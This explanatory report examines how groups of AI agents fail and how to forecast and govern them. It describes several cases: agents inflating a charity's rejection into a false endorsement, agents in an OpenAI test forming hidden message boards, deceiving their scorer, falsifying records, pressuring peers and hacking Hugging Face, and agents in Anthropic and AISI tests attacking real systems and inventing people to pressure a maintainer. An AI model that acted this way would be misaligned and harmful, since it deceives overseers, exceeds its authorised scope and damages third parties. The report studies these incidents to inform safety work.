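During the poverty project, the agents made a website that checks which benefits a person can claim, and offered it to charities. Heifer International sent a polite and probably automated rejection. The agents recorded the reply as evidence that their tool was useful, and decided to mention it whenever they approached anyone else. By the end of the campaign they were telling people that Heifer's staff used the tool to check over 100 million possible recipients and had cut screening time by 90%. This could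 have happened without any agent intending to deceive, if each retelling exaggerated a little more than the last.

Correcting the agents did not always work. They once spent a day searching for a document that had never existed, and when people told them this, they took it as a denial of what they had experienced. In a game with secret saboteurs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 announced in the group chat that it was a saboteur, then denied having said so. Another agent produced the timestamped records, but by evening the group distrusted the records rather than Sonnet. Laboratory groups also drift towards the majority view, but there a researcher had planted the disagreement, whereas in the Village it arose by accident.

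The agents also had trouble telling when a job was done. When asked how they might use a tool for getting people to do physical tasks, they proposed a scavenger hunt and, within five minutes, had added buried time capsules, environmental sensors and events across 24 time zones. Each addition made some sense given the one before, but the plan produced no results.

Kozobarich does not claim to have measured how often any of this happens. An essay is more likely to include memorable failures than a dull week of competent work, the models changed over time, and no agent tried the same goals alone for comparison. This evidence from the Village therefore cannot establish that groups do worse than individuals. The Village is useful for prediction because it reveals questions that people had not thought to ask. Probably nobody had planned to test whether agents would turn a rejection letter into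 an endorsement. Observing it turned an unknown unknown into a known unknown that someone can now write a test for.

### Collective failures inside Anthropic

Companies that develop AI also run large groups of agents for their own work. Andrew Hall and four colleagues at Anthropic compared the company's internal groups, which range from a few agents to thousands, with five failures that political economists know from human societies:

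- the tragedy of the commons, where members use up a shared resource;
- rule proliferation, where rules accumulate until they get in the way;
- coordination failure, where members who want the same thing make choices that do not fit together;
- information cascades, where members copy one another instead of using their own evidence;
- free riding, where members leave the work to others.

Anthropic had seen four of the five in its own systems, and all five can occur even when each member acts sensibly. Rule proliferation, perhaps the least obvious of the five for software, appeared in an earlier experiment that Kozobarich describes. Hall asked agents to write a constitution for making policy recommendations, and it grew from 200 words to nearly 10,000. The agents spent more time debating procedure than policy.

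Hall and his colleagues then recreated the failures under controlled conditions and tried remedies that have worked for people, namely different rules, procedures or incentives. They call the results an early hint of which remedies carry over to agents, and are optimistic about fixing some of the problems, at least in the short run. Observation establishes that a failure happens in real work, and an experiment can then show whether a remedy causes an improvement. But a remedy that works in a reproduction might still fail in the original system, where thousands of agents may be doing unscripted work.

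Knowing that four of the five failures have occurred also helps another company decide what to look for, but not how often to expect it. A company with 50 agents cannot work out from Anthropic's experience whether free riding will happen every day or once a year.

### What developers worry about

The people who build agent products see failures that never reach the public. Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers from different product teams at IBM for *The Perils of Agency*. Among the concerns arising from the nature of agents, the most common was inaccuracy, which 19 developers raised, often because errors build up over many steps. Ten worried that the systems an agent can reach could be damaged or attacked. One said that a security team had flagged an agent for trying to find and delete a computer's root folder, which contains everything else on it. Eight mentioned agents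 breaking the rules they had been given, and eight mentioned the difficulty of getting the same behaviour twice.

Developers gave priority to risks to the agent's performance, its adoption or the client's needs over effects further from the product, such as job losses and privacy risks for users. They hesitated over safeguards that would delay the product or that seemed to be someone else's responsibility. Their incident reports and test results will therefore probably contain more information about failed tasks than about harm to people who never use the product.

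Even for the risks they did address, the developers lacked reliable ways to tell whether their safeguards worked. Many safeguards also made the product less of an agent, by narrowing its goals, restricting its tools or requiring a person to approve its actions. Such restrictions seem to be common elsewhere. Stein cites a survey in which 68% of organisations using agents restricted them, typically to ten steps or fewer before a person intervened. If an agent in such a product never does anything remarkable, it may lack the ability, or the restrictions may have stopped it first.

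Lee and colleagues recruited only developers who had already worked on these risks, at a single company with its own AI ethics board. Teams with less experience or support may overlook more. The counts also cover only what people chose to discuss in an hour, so 16 developers who did not mention inaccuracy may still have had inaccurate agents.

### What usage records miss

The largest gap is private use. Anthropic's analysis of 400,000 sessions left out Claude Code running without a person in the conversation, which Anthropic calls a substantial share of activity. This use matters most for predicting what agents do when they work unsupervised for longer. Outsiders know even less about agents inside AI companies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing regular figures on how well people oversee a company's internal agents,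 and gives some for Anthropic, but the company chooses what to release. METR got unusually good access when it assessed how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Yet Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers move faster. As a result, readers cannot check much of the evidence behind METR's conclusions.

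Samples of tool calls can also miss rare events. Even if a million randomly chosen calls included no disaster, the true rate could plausibly be as high as three in a million. To protect privacy, Anthropic groups similar actions and drops any group that comes from too few customers, so its published results would not show a dangerous new use by a single customer. Its method also treats each call separately, so it could miss a harmful plan made up of calls that each look ordinary.

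Finally, records of use contain only what somebody asked for or an agent tried. In a year of bookings, the travel company might never see its assistant hire a stranger to queue at an embassy for a customer's visa. The records would not show whether the assistant was unable to do it or no customer had needed a visa badly enough to ask.

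## An investigated incident: the OpenAI agents that organised themselves in July 2026

Outsiders seldom see what agents do inside an AI company, but in August 2026 two reports described one case in detail. In July, OpenAI had run agents on a hacking test in which each was supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The two reports, published on the same day, were OpenAI's technical report and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

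### A test with tasks that no model had solved

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent gets a program with a known security flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from hacking, to measure the most they could do. Agents were instructed to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other route would count as a failure.

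Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI says no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% cannot be solved using the specified vulnerability. This estimate may be higher than OpenAI's figure because OpenAI's scoring accepted a correct flag however the agent got it, so a model could pass some of these tasks by another route.

The 198 unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. This is strong evidence that getting stuck led agents to look for help. But an agent with an impossible task also keeps working for longer, so these figures don't separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of extra time.

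### How the group formed

The agents ran on separate virtual computers, but all could fetch software packages from one shared service inside OpenAI. On 8 July, an agent that had judged its task impossible found that it could leave notes for other agents on this service. It posted a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files.

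The agents took less than four hours to find a way to work out the flag for any task, according to Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators. They could have submitted their flags and passed. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym, and they believed that the scorer would also check the record of their actions and reject any flag they had got in the wrong way. Most of the agents' work over the next few days was an attempt to fool this check, which OpenAI had not set up.

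Predicting what the agents did required knowing both how OpenAI scored the test and what the agents believed about the scoring. Someone who knew only how OpenAI scored it might have predicted that the agents would submit their flags and stop.

### What the group could do that one agent could not

About ten hours after the first message, another agent arrived with the same task as the message board's founder and a much larger computing budget. The founder sent it a file of notes, and the newcomer became the main coordinator. It assigned other agents to three projects: replacing the programs they had to attack with easier ones, altering the records of their actions, and interfering with the scoring. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all assignments, and the agents that received them often passed on parts of the work. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had received work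 that traced back to this coordinator.

The agents also invented rules for working together. They set up personal mailboxes, used words such as "hold" and "veto" to stop one another from acting, and began signing messages cryptographically after one agent accidentally posted under another's name. These rules worked unevenly. One agent invited objections to a high-stakes step but allowed only about 40 seconds for them, and another acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

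METR judged that even very long-lived agents of similar ability probably could not have reached some of the group's milestones alone. The best argument for this is that some experiments end the experimenter's own run. An agent stops running when it submits its answer, so a lone agent can never find out how the scorer handled it. In a group of 1,200, the agent can arrange for the information to reach the others, which can continue without it. Several agents did this, and one of them revealed part of the command that started the scorer. The coordinator had other agents recruit volunteers that had little budget left, and the recruiters sometimes pressured reluctant agents.

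Nobody has tested the rest of this judgement by giving a single agent the whole group's computing budget, and the controlled experiments on groups showed how much that comparison matters. The group never found a general way to fool the scorer during the period METR studied. METR could not tell how much the coordination helped the agents and how much it distracted them.

The incident also went against what some experiments suggested. In the largest groups of Sonnet 5 agents that shared a computing budget, for example, most agents did nothing. Among the hundreds of agents on OpenAI's message board, METR noticed no free riding, and many agents risked their own task to help the others. The comparison is rough, because the models and their training differed and METR's records cover only agents that used the board. Still, a forecast that large groups of agents would be mostly idle would have been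 badly wrong.

### The attack on Hugging Face

On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that people had left exposed on the internet, and shared them on the board. Early the next morning, the agent extracted private data from one of the company's servers. Other agents then left their projects to join the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% took part. They ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

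The two reports explain the attack differently. OpenAI says the agents expected Hugging Face to host solutions to their tasks. METR used an AI model to sort the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. METR found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 89 wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts, and 21 mentioned helping their peers. An agent could have several reasons, but learning about the scorer was the main one for about 60% and finding solutions or records for about 30%. METR did not have time to check this sorting closely. If it is roughly right, hiding the answers better would not have removed the agents' main reason for attacking.

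Agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One noted this but carried on, giving the reason "task impossible, peers doing it". A few held back. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it would mean manipulating a real person. A search of about 1,300 agents' records found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did. Some raised their concerns on the message board instead, as if it were the proper authority.

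OpenAI did not stop the attack. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large proportion of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment, and METR does not know why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July and announced on 16 July that someone had broken in. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a worried customer, and did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July. The attack might have gone much further if the coordinators had kept running, so its final size is a poor guide to how large such an event can get.

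### A shared service, long runs and thousands of agents

The agents sent messages through a feature of the shared service that nobody had thought of as a means of communication, and later used the same service to reach the internet. The simulated hide-and-seek players similarly found a use for boxes that the researchers had not expected. A list of the agents' tools and their purposes would have missed both uses of the service, because it would have described the service as a way to install software. Testers would have had to ask what an agent could change on the service and who else could see the change.

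OpenAI gave its agents different reasoning budgets, some far larger than its customers can use, and found that agents with larger budgets were more likely to join the message board. A larger budget allows a longer run, which gives an agent more chances to find the board even if its behaviour doesn't change during the run. OpenAI also found that agents turned to more forbidden methods as they went on, so their chance of joining in each hour probably rose too.

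The number of agents may have mattered most. OpenAI launched tens of thousands. If there were 20,000, and one agent in 10,000 would think of starting a message board, the chance that at least one would do so is about 86%. A trial with 100 agents would have had only a 1% chance of revealing this behaviour. Once one agent had started the board, the others only had to find it. The 1,200 agents that used it would be 6% of 20,000, so a tester who examined a few typical runs could easily have concluded that the agents were working separately as intended.

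### Warnings from May to July

Hammond and colleagues had described this type of event in 2025, and *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* had warned of rogue swarms, meaning large groups of agents acting together against their developers' wishes. OpenAI could not have learned from either work which test to watch or when, but by the end of June it had much more specific evidence of its own.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
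|---|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, one left a note on the shared service asking others for a missing file | |
| 26 May | Some reached the internet through the service | At about this time, an internal team saw an agent using a message board |
| 26 June | Some took administrator control of the service | |
| 27 June | Their activity set off a security alert | Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and a message board, and advised that the run need not stop |
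| 4 July | Their heavy use put the service out of action | Staff rebuilt the service, which erased the messages, and closed the routes they knew of |
| 7 July | New ExploitGym runs began | Staff had approved the restart |
| 8 July | They started new message boards | OpenAI stopped the runs on 19 July, after another alert |

On 6 July, someone who knew all this could reasonably have predicted that the agents would build another message board. They had been using such boards for two months, during which OpenAI had trained the model that later led the attack, and the rebuilt service was still shared. The first new messages appeared within about 20 hours of the restart. There was also a precedent for the target, because agents had used other people's exposed Hugging Face credentials in May. The scale of the attack was much harder to foresee.

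But the people deciding whether to restart did not know all this. The staff who responded on 27 June had identified the message board, yet OpenAI says that its existence and significance "were not apparent" to the leaders responsible for incident response in early July. Some of Anthropic's groups of agents failed in a similar way on hidden-profile tasks, when the agents together had the facts they needed but did not combine them.

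The warnings look clearer in hindsight than they were. OpenAI found many of the early signs only when it searched back through millions of records, already knowing what to look for. It has not said how many other alerts its staff received in June, so outsiders cannot judge how much the one on 27 June stood out. However, OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

Tracking the overall rate of unauthorised communication would not have given much warning either. In one of the training runs that produced the main model, that rate stayed roughly level while the rate of serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply.

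### Was it a rare accident?

OpenAI describes the incident as "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", in which tasks were impossible, models persisted for a very long time, and messages drew other agents away from their goal. It stresses that the agents ran without the safeguards in its products. When OpenAI later repeated ExploitGym tests with the instructions and scaffold its customers use, agents' propensity to break into systems outside the task fell more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also found that its automated reviewer, which checks risky actions before an agent carries them out, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it examined. Both results are preliminary, but they give good reason to expect this behaviour to be much rarer in ordinary products.

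A hundredfold reduction is less reassuring when there are more agents. If safeguards cut the share of agents that would try to break into an outside system from one in 100 to one in 10,000, a company running 20,000 agents should still expect about two to try. If those two can tell the others how they did it, the final number could be much larger.

The word "rare" is also less convincing for tests than for products, because the three ingredients did not come together by chance. OpenAI had deliberately trained the main model to be persistent and to work with other agents. Its investigation found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting weaknesses in their surroundings, and had also reinforced improvised message boards. Over a fifth of the test consisted of tasks that no model had solved. Developers and government testers also routinely switch off safeguards when they measure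 hacking ability. Any large test that gave this model impossible tasks and a shared service would have combined much the same ingredients. They had already come together on a smaller scale in June.

METR did not establish whether the incident was rare, because its agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of a wider pattern. It found no agent that had concluded the attack was an intended part of the test. This makes it unlikely that the agents simply misunderstood the limits of their task, a problem that clearer instructions might have fixed.

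### Four lessons from the Cooperative AI Foundation

In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Will Anderson, the Cooperative AI Foundation's research strategist, compares this incident with two others. He argues that the first lesson is that a group of safe agents is not necessarily safe. OpenAI's agents used one another's discoveries and cited one another's behaviour as a reason to continue. But Anderson points out that agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. The board may have made agents behave worse or brought together agents that were already misbehaving. An experiment could separate these explanations by showing a message board to a randomly chosen half of a set of agents.

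Anderson's second lesson is that copies of a model can go wrong together when they are in the same situation. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of OpenAI's internal research model, and most of the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. This does not prove that the research model was more inclined to attack, because OpenAI has not published how many agents of each kind it launched. Being stuck on a test was enough to lead the agents to attack. They did not need a secret goal that they pursued everywhere, which is what many safety tests look for.

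The third lesson, that rogue groups will tend to have more ambitious goals than single agents, has the least support, and Anderson calls the evidence for it mixed. He reasons that an agent with an ambitious goal needs more help and so has more reason to recruit others. In this case the agents did look for help mainly when they were stuck, but the group still had the modest goal of passing a test.

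Finally, Anderson warns that training agents out of one kind of bad group behaviour may produce another. OpenAI believes that its agents' improvised message boards grew out of training that rewarded them for working together through an official tool. One agent that was asked to sacrifice its run reasoned, "We should obey collective." But when Anthropic trained Claude to stand up to hostile agents, Claude began to lie, form cartels and threaten rivals in a simulated business. Anthropic left that training out of a later model, Opus 4.8, and the behaviour disappeared.

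### What the investigators could not see

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI. The company set the dates and questions they could cover and could remove private information from their report. They say they disclosed in the text any other removal that was important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They also acknowledge that they made some judgement calls in drafting so as not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's report omits the exact instructions it gave the agents, which makes the test harder for others to repeat.

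The findings depended heavily on which records OpenAI supplied. On their first two visits, the investigators had records from about 285 agents, which turned out to contain only around 30% of the relevant activity. They asked for more, and by the third visit had records from about 1,300 agents. They learned only then that agents had falsified parts of their own records. To check how complete the larger set was, METR picked 100 messages at random and identified the agent that had likely written the message in 99 cases. With a sample of that size, the share across all messages could plausibly be anywhere from about 95% to nearly 100%.

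About 7% of the records contained false entries. The ones METR noticed were all small, obvious tests, but METR could not rule out better-hidden ones. Many records were also missing part of an agent's activity.

A single record often ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators delegated most of the reading to AI assistants based on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These assistants made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One failed to make clear that a plainly deceptive action was deceptive. METR saw no sign that the assistants lied, but is not confident that it would have noticed. The totals for agents and messages are probably more reliable than the accounts of motives, which depend more on the assistants' judgement.

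Another gap, especially important for prediction, is that the records cover only agents that used the main message board. Without a comparison group, the records cannot show why thousands of other agents did not join, or whether those agents had easier tasks, smaller budgets or better judgement.

### Incidents at Anthropic and AISI

A single agent can do serious damage without the coordination seen in the OpenAI case. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during hacking tests. It had told the models that they had no internet access, but an error in the set-up had connected them. Each run involved one agent, and none tried to coordinate with others or hide what it had done. As at OpenAI, the models kept pursuing their assigned task when they should have stopped.

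In July, Anthropic said that the models had attacked because they believed everything was simulated, but by September it had concluded that they tended to dismiss evidence that their surroundings were real. Researchers added stronger signs that the internet was real and reran the most serious case, in which Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to a public software collection. The model acknowledged possible harm more readily but still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. An agent's stated reasons are therefore weak evidence of what it would do if those reasons no longer applied, so claims about motives in the OpenAI case also call for caution.

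Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed behaviour this serious. The company had never run a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs that it was simulated with signs that it was real. It has since built such a test, in which Mythos 5 takes a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models do so about 30% of the time.

The incidents also show that monitoring is hard to rely on. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but OpenAI made this assessment after it knew what had happened. When Anthropic tested its new reasoning monitors on its own incidents, they missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led them to treat the situation as not real. Other safeguards, which can block actions as they happen, did catch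 it.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a case closer to OpenAI's because it involved some cooperation. In July 2026, AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models and deliberately gave them internet access. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst one, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused.

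One agent also left public messages offering to work with others on the same exercise, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. Improvised cooperation is therefore not limited to OpenAI's models or its shared service. AISI also found that errors in the instructions had made some tasks look impossible, as some of OpenAI's were. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed for a proper solution, so impossible tasks may make such behaviour more likely but are not necessary for it.

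### From one case to a frequency

One well-documented case is enough to prove that something is possible. Before July 2026, people could reasonably doubt that agents that were supposed to work separately would find one another, divide up work and attack a real company without anyone telling them to. That doubt is no longer reasonable, and it would still be unreasonable if METR's figures were badly wrong and only 100 agents had taken part in the attack instead of 700.

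We can infer very little from this case about how often this will happen. Estimating the frequency requires a count of comparable tests, and nobody has published one. If this was the one bad outcome in ten such tests, the true rate could plausibly be between 0.3% and 45%. If it was the only one in 1,000, the rate could be between 0.003% and 0.6%. Both ranges assume that the tests were alike and independent, but agents in later tests may have learned from earlier ones, and OpenAI has since removed the shared service from these tests and withdrawn the model.

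By AISI's count, Mythos 5 acted without authorisation in nine of 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35 (3%), assuming no run involved both models. But the runs were not independent, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort and some agents built on what others had left behind. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

Anthropic searched about 481 million records and found no further incidents as serious as its four, which involved seven runs. Dividing seven by 481 million would give a tiny but meaningless rate, because most of the records came from agents that had no internet access and no reason to attack anything. Legally required incident reports will have the same weakness if they give the number of incidents but not the number of agents that ran in similar conditions without one.

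## How planners and expert bodies describe the uncertainty

Governments and companies have to make decisions about groups of AI agents before anyone knows how often such groups will do harm. Expert bodies, scenario writers and risk managers describe this uncertainty to them in different ways. One way to compare these descriptions is by how each would help decision-makers consider the possibility that, next year, teams of agents will be able to do things no single agent can do today.

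### Expert assessment and the evidence dilemma

The broadest expert assessment is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Over 100 experts contributed, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers. The report recommends no particular policies. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI systems improve quickly but evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, cites an older version called the Collingridge dilemma, in which people often cannot anticipate a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily.

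How bad the dilemma is depends on whether a government can change its mind. Suppose a rule on teams of agents would cost 10 a year in lost benefits. There is a 20% chance that the teams are dangerous, in which case having no rule would cost 100 a year. A study will settle the matter in one year. Over ten years:

- a permanent rule costs 100;
- waiting for the study costs 38 on average, made up of 20 in the first year and 18 for the 20% chance of needing the rule for the other nine;
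- a rule that starts now and ends if the study finds no danger costs 28 on average.

Acting early is therefore the best choice if the government can repeal the rule and the worst if it cannot. These figures apply only if the rule works, the study arrives on time and society can recover from a bad first year. If society could not recover, waiting would look much worse.

Expert assessments also go out of date quickly. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. If "reliably" means 80% of the time, the figure METR published that May for Claude Mythos Preview was six times as long.

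A second assessment, the 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), deals more directly with groups of agents. It lists research priorities that grew out of a meeting in May with participants from 13 countries. Its companion report on agents matches ten hazards to ten principles for reducing them. One principle is multi-agent stability, which means resistance to failures that arise from how agents interact. The report recommends studying how errors spread and build up between agents, and testing the whole group even if every member has passed its own tests.

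This is good advice, and the experiments on groups support it, but it doesn't specify which new abilities a planner should test the group for. The companion report covers known categories of risk and describes finding new ones as an open problem. It also leaves out agents that work exactly as their engineers intended but pursue the wrong goals.

The principle of multi-agent stability mostly concerns groups of agents that break down through poor coordination, feedback loops or errors that spread. In July 2026, the month the Singapore Consensus appeared, OpenAI's agents coordinated well enough to attack a company. A planner who looked only for signs of breakdown could have taken their coordination as a good sign. Other principles on the list would have helped in that case, especially the one that limits each agent's access to what its task requires.

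### Scenarios

Scenarios are well suited to "what if" questions because a planner can suppose that something is true and work out what follows without first showing that it is likely.

For the international report, Bengio and colleagues drew on scenario research by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. They consider three paths to 2030 plausible. Progress could slow or level off, for example because data or energy runs short. It could continue at recent rates, or it could accelerate dramatically if AI begins to speed up AI research. Teams of agents could gain a new ability on any of these paths, because even if models stopped improving, somebody could find a better way to organise the existing ones.

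The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* varies whether automated research makes AI improve quickly or progress levels off, and whether one developer dominates or many compete. The Centre also considered other factors and arrived at five scenarios, each with two endings.

In the Plateau scenario, developers run short of good training data, agents lose track during long tasks, and progress has stalled by late 2026. A leading company then bets on one enormous training run. In the first ending, the run disappoints, investors leave, and people have time to adapt to the AI they already have. In the second, the run succeeds, and a rival publishes the weights of a similar model. Researchers remove that model's safeguards, and criminals use it to automate hacking. The agents' insights may be shallow, but small companies and local governments cannot cope with the number of attacks.

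That second ending comes close to the question about teams, although the agents gain their power from numbers rather than teamwork. The Centre's two main variables don't include how well agents work together. A planner can add this as a third variable and try out a policy in each version of the future, to learn what the policy depends on without having to predict which future will arrive. For instance, a policy of testing every agent separately might work if agents remain poor at cooperating but fail if they are good at it.

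Scenario writers usually attach no probabilities, for three sound reasons. First, a scenario combines many assumptions, so any exact version of it is unlikely. Plateau has four main assumptions, about data, agents, adoption and funding. If each had a 60% chance and they were independent, all four would hold only 13% of the time. They are not independent, since investors would probably leave if agents disappointed them, but nobody has measured how strongly they are linked. Second, there is no set of similar cases from which to calculate odds, which is what Knight meant by uncertainty. Third, a planner who sees one scenario given a 50% chance and another 10% may prepare only for the first.

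But planners cannot avoid probability altogether, because they have limited money. Suppose a safeguard costs 10 and would prevent a loss of 200 in one scenario. It is worth buying if that scenario has more than a 5% chance, so the planner only needs to judge whether the probability is above 5%. The Centre makes such judgements in words when it calls its scenarios plausible and futures without disruption unlikely.

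Scenarios also need updating. The Plateau scenario's account of 2026 has already turned out wrong, because agents went from tasks of several hours to tasks of about a week. Progress could still level off later, so a planner might keep the scenario and change its dates.

### Risk registers and staged testing

A company about to deploy agents needs something more specific. Many companies use a risk register, a list of what could go wrong and what the company will do about it. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) sets out a method for writing one, the Agentic Risk and Capability Framework, which Singapore's government technology agency helped to develop.

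Each entry has three parts. The first is an element of the system, which can be a component such as memory, a design feature such as access controls, or a capability. Khoo and colleagues use "capability" for a kind of action an agent can take, such as making a payment. The second is how the element fails, for example through the agent's own error, manipulation by an outsider or a faulty tool. The third is the resulting harm. For the travel assistant, one entry might be that a malicious website (manipulation) uses the assistant's internet access (capability) to obtain customers' passport details (harm).

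The framework has 20 elements, three types of failure and nine categories of harm, which give 540 combinations. Many of them make no sense, but going through them can reveal risks the company had missed. Listing actions instead of tools also helps with the first known unknown, what systems can do with new tools. If the company replaces one search tool with another, the entry for internet access still applies. A tool that allows a new kind of action would need a new entry, and somebody would have to notice that the action was new.

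Khoo and colleagues suggest including only risks supported by academic research or a real case, to keep the register manageable. This excludes fanciful risks, but it could also exclude an ability that no team has yet shown. OpenAI's message board might have passed this filter, because researchers had already warned about rogue groups of agents. It would have been harder to identify from a list of the system's elements, because the agents were supposed to work separately and an accurate description of the design would not have included a group.

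Khoo and colleagues expect significant risk to remain even after a company applies several controls. A company can set aside time and money for problems it has not listed, as aerospace planners did in the 1960s.

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) identifies six types of failure in groups of agents that one organisation controls. The examples in the table apply them to a travel company that divides its work among several agents.

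| Type of failure | Example at the travel company |
|---|---|
| One agent's error spreads | The flight agent gets the arrival date wrong, so the hotel agent books the wrong nights |
| Communication fails | Two agents keep asking each other for the same passport number |
| Similar agents share a weakness | Every agent misreads an airline's new date format |
| Agents conform | Three reviewers approve a bad itinerary because the first one did |
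| Agents misjudge what others know | The booking agent wrongly assumes that the visa agent knows the traveller's nationality |
| Agents' aims conflict | The flight agent saves £40 with a 5 a.m. arrival, and the hotel agent pays £90 for an extra night |

In all six failures, the group does worse than its owner hoped. Reid and colleagues chose this emphasis because in 2025 most organisations' problems came from unreliable agents rather than overly capable ones. The emphasis was reasonable then and probably still suits most companies. But a company could check for all six failures, find none, and still not know whether its agents had gained an ability it did not want them to have.

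Reid and colleagues also recommend staged testing, in which a company starts with simulations and gradually exposes the system to real consequences. Along the way, the company compares several kinds of evidence, including records of use and deliberate attempts to make the system fail. Staged testing can reveal abilities that nobody listed, but only if they appear before the last stage.

Whether they do depends partly on the size of the steps. Suppose again that one agent in 10,000 would start a message board. A company that multiplies its agents by ten at each stage, from 10 to 10,000, runs only 1,110 agents before the last stage, so it has about a 10% chance of seeing a board by then. If it doubles the number each time, it runs about 10,000 agents before the last stage, and the chance rises to 64%. But doubling takes 11 stages instead of four, which slows the launch. To get the warning,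 the company also has to watch for messages between agents that are supposed to be separate.

### Restraint until tests show safety

People who agree about the uncertainty still disagree about what to do, and some would hold back. In *It's time to press pause*, Nageswaran (2026), the Indian government's chief economic adviser, calls for "abundant caution" because AI does not know what it does not know. He begins with an exercise in which 20 researchers spent two weeks trying to break agents that had real email accounts and could run commands on a computer. They documented 11 successes. Agents disclosed private medical records, wiped email servers and, in one case, accepted a fake governance document that gave an attacker lasting control. The exercise proves that such failures are possible, but it cannot show how common they would be in ordinary use, because the researchers were trying to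 cause them.

The sociologist Charles Perrow made a more general argument for restraint in his book *Normal Accidents*. *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* (2023) summarises his argument as saying that major accidents are nearly unavoidable in complex, tightly coupled systems that run for long enough. A system is complex if its parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned, and tightly coupled if a failure in one part reaches the next before anyone can step in. Accidents are "normal" in the sense that they result from the system's design, even if they are rare. For example, an accident with a one in 1,000 chance of happening each day has about a 31% chance of happening at least once in a year.

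OpenAI's test had both features, since a service for installing software turned out to carry messages and dozens of agents were using it within hours. On Perrow's theory, a more capable team could cause an accident without any new flaw if its parts had more ways to interact.

However, the theory is a problem for anyone who wants to wait for tests. If accidents come from interactions that nobody planned, testers may not think to try those interactions. Even if they know what to look for, they need about 30,000 trials without a disaster to be 95% confident that the disaster rate is below one in 10,000. With 1,200 agents per trial, that is 36 million agent runs, and testers would have to start again for a new model. A pause until tests show safety may therefore never end unless it has a stated standard of safety.

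In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that restricting a technology with many good uses to stop a few bad actors can deprive the wider public of it. Dean Ball, who co-wrote the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that adopting the wrong rules too early could lock society into a worse order. He thinks nobody yet knows enough about the technology to govern it.

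Defenders of restraint can answer that restraint can be partial. Perrow's theory suggests a narrower remedy than a general pause: loosening the coupling. A company could make agents' payments wait an hour before they go through, or stop large groups of agents from sharing a service. These limits are much less disruptive than a general pause, and the company can remove them later. The case for stricter limits is strongest where a step is irreversible, such as publishing a model's weights.

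### Resilience to failures that nobody predicted

Others would shift effort from preventing every failure towards surviving the ones that happen. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and want it to become central. They expect AI to transform society at a pace that depends more on how quickly people and organisations change than on progress in AI itself. An earlier essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, predicted that this transformation would take decades.

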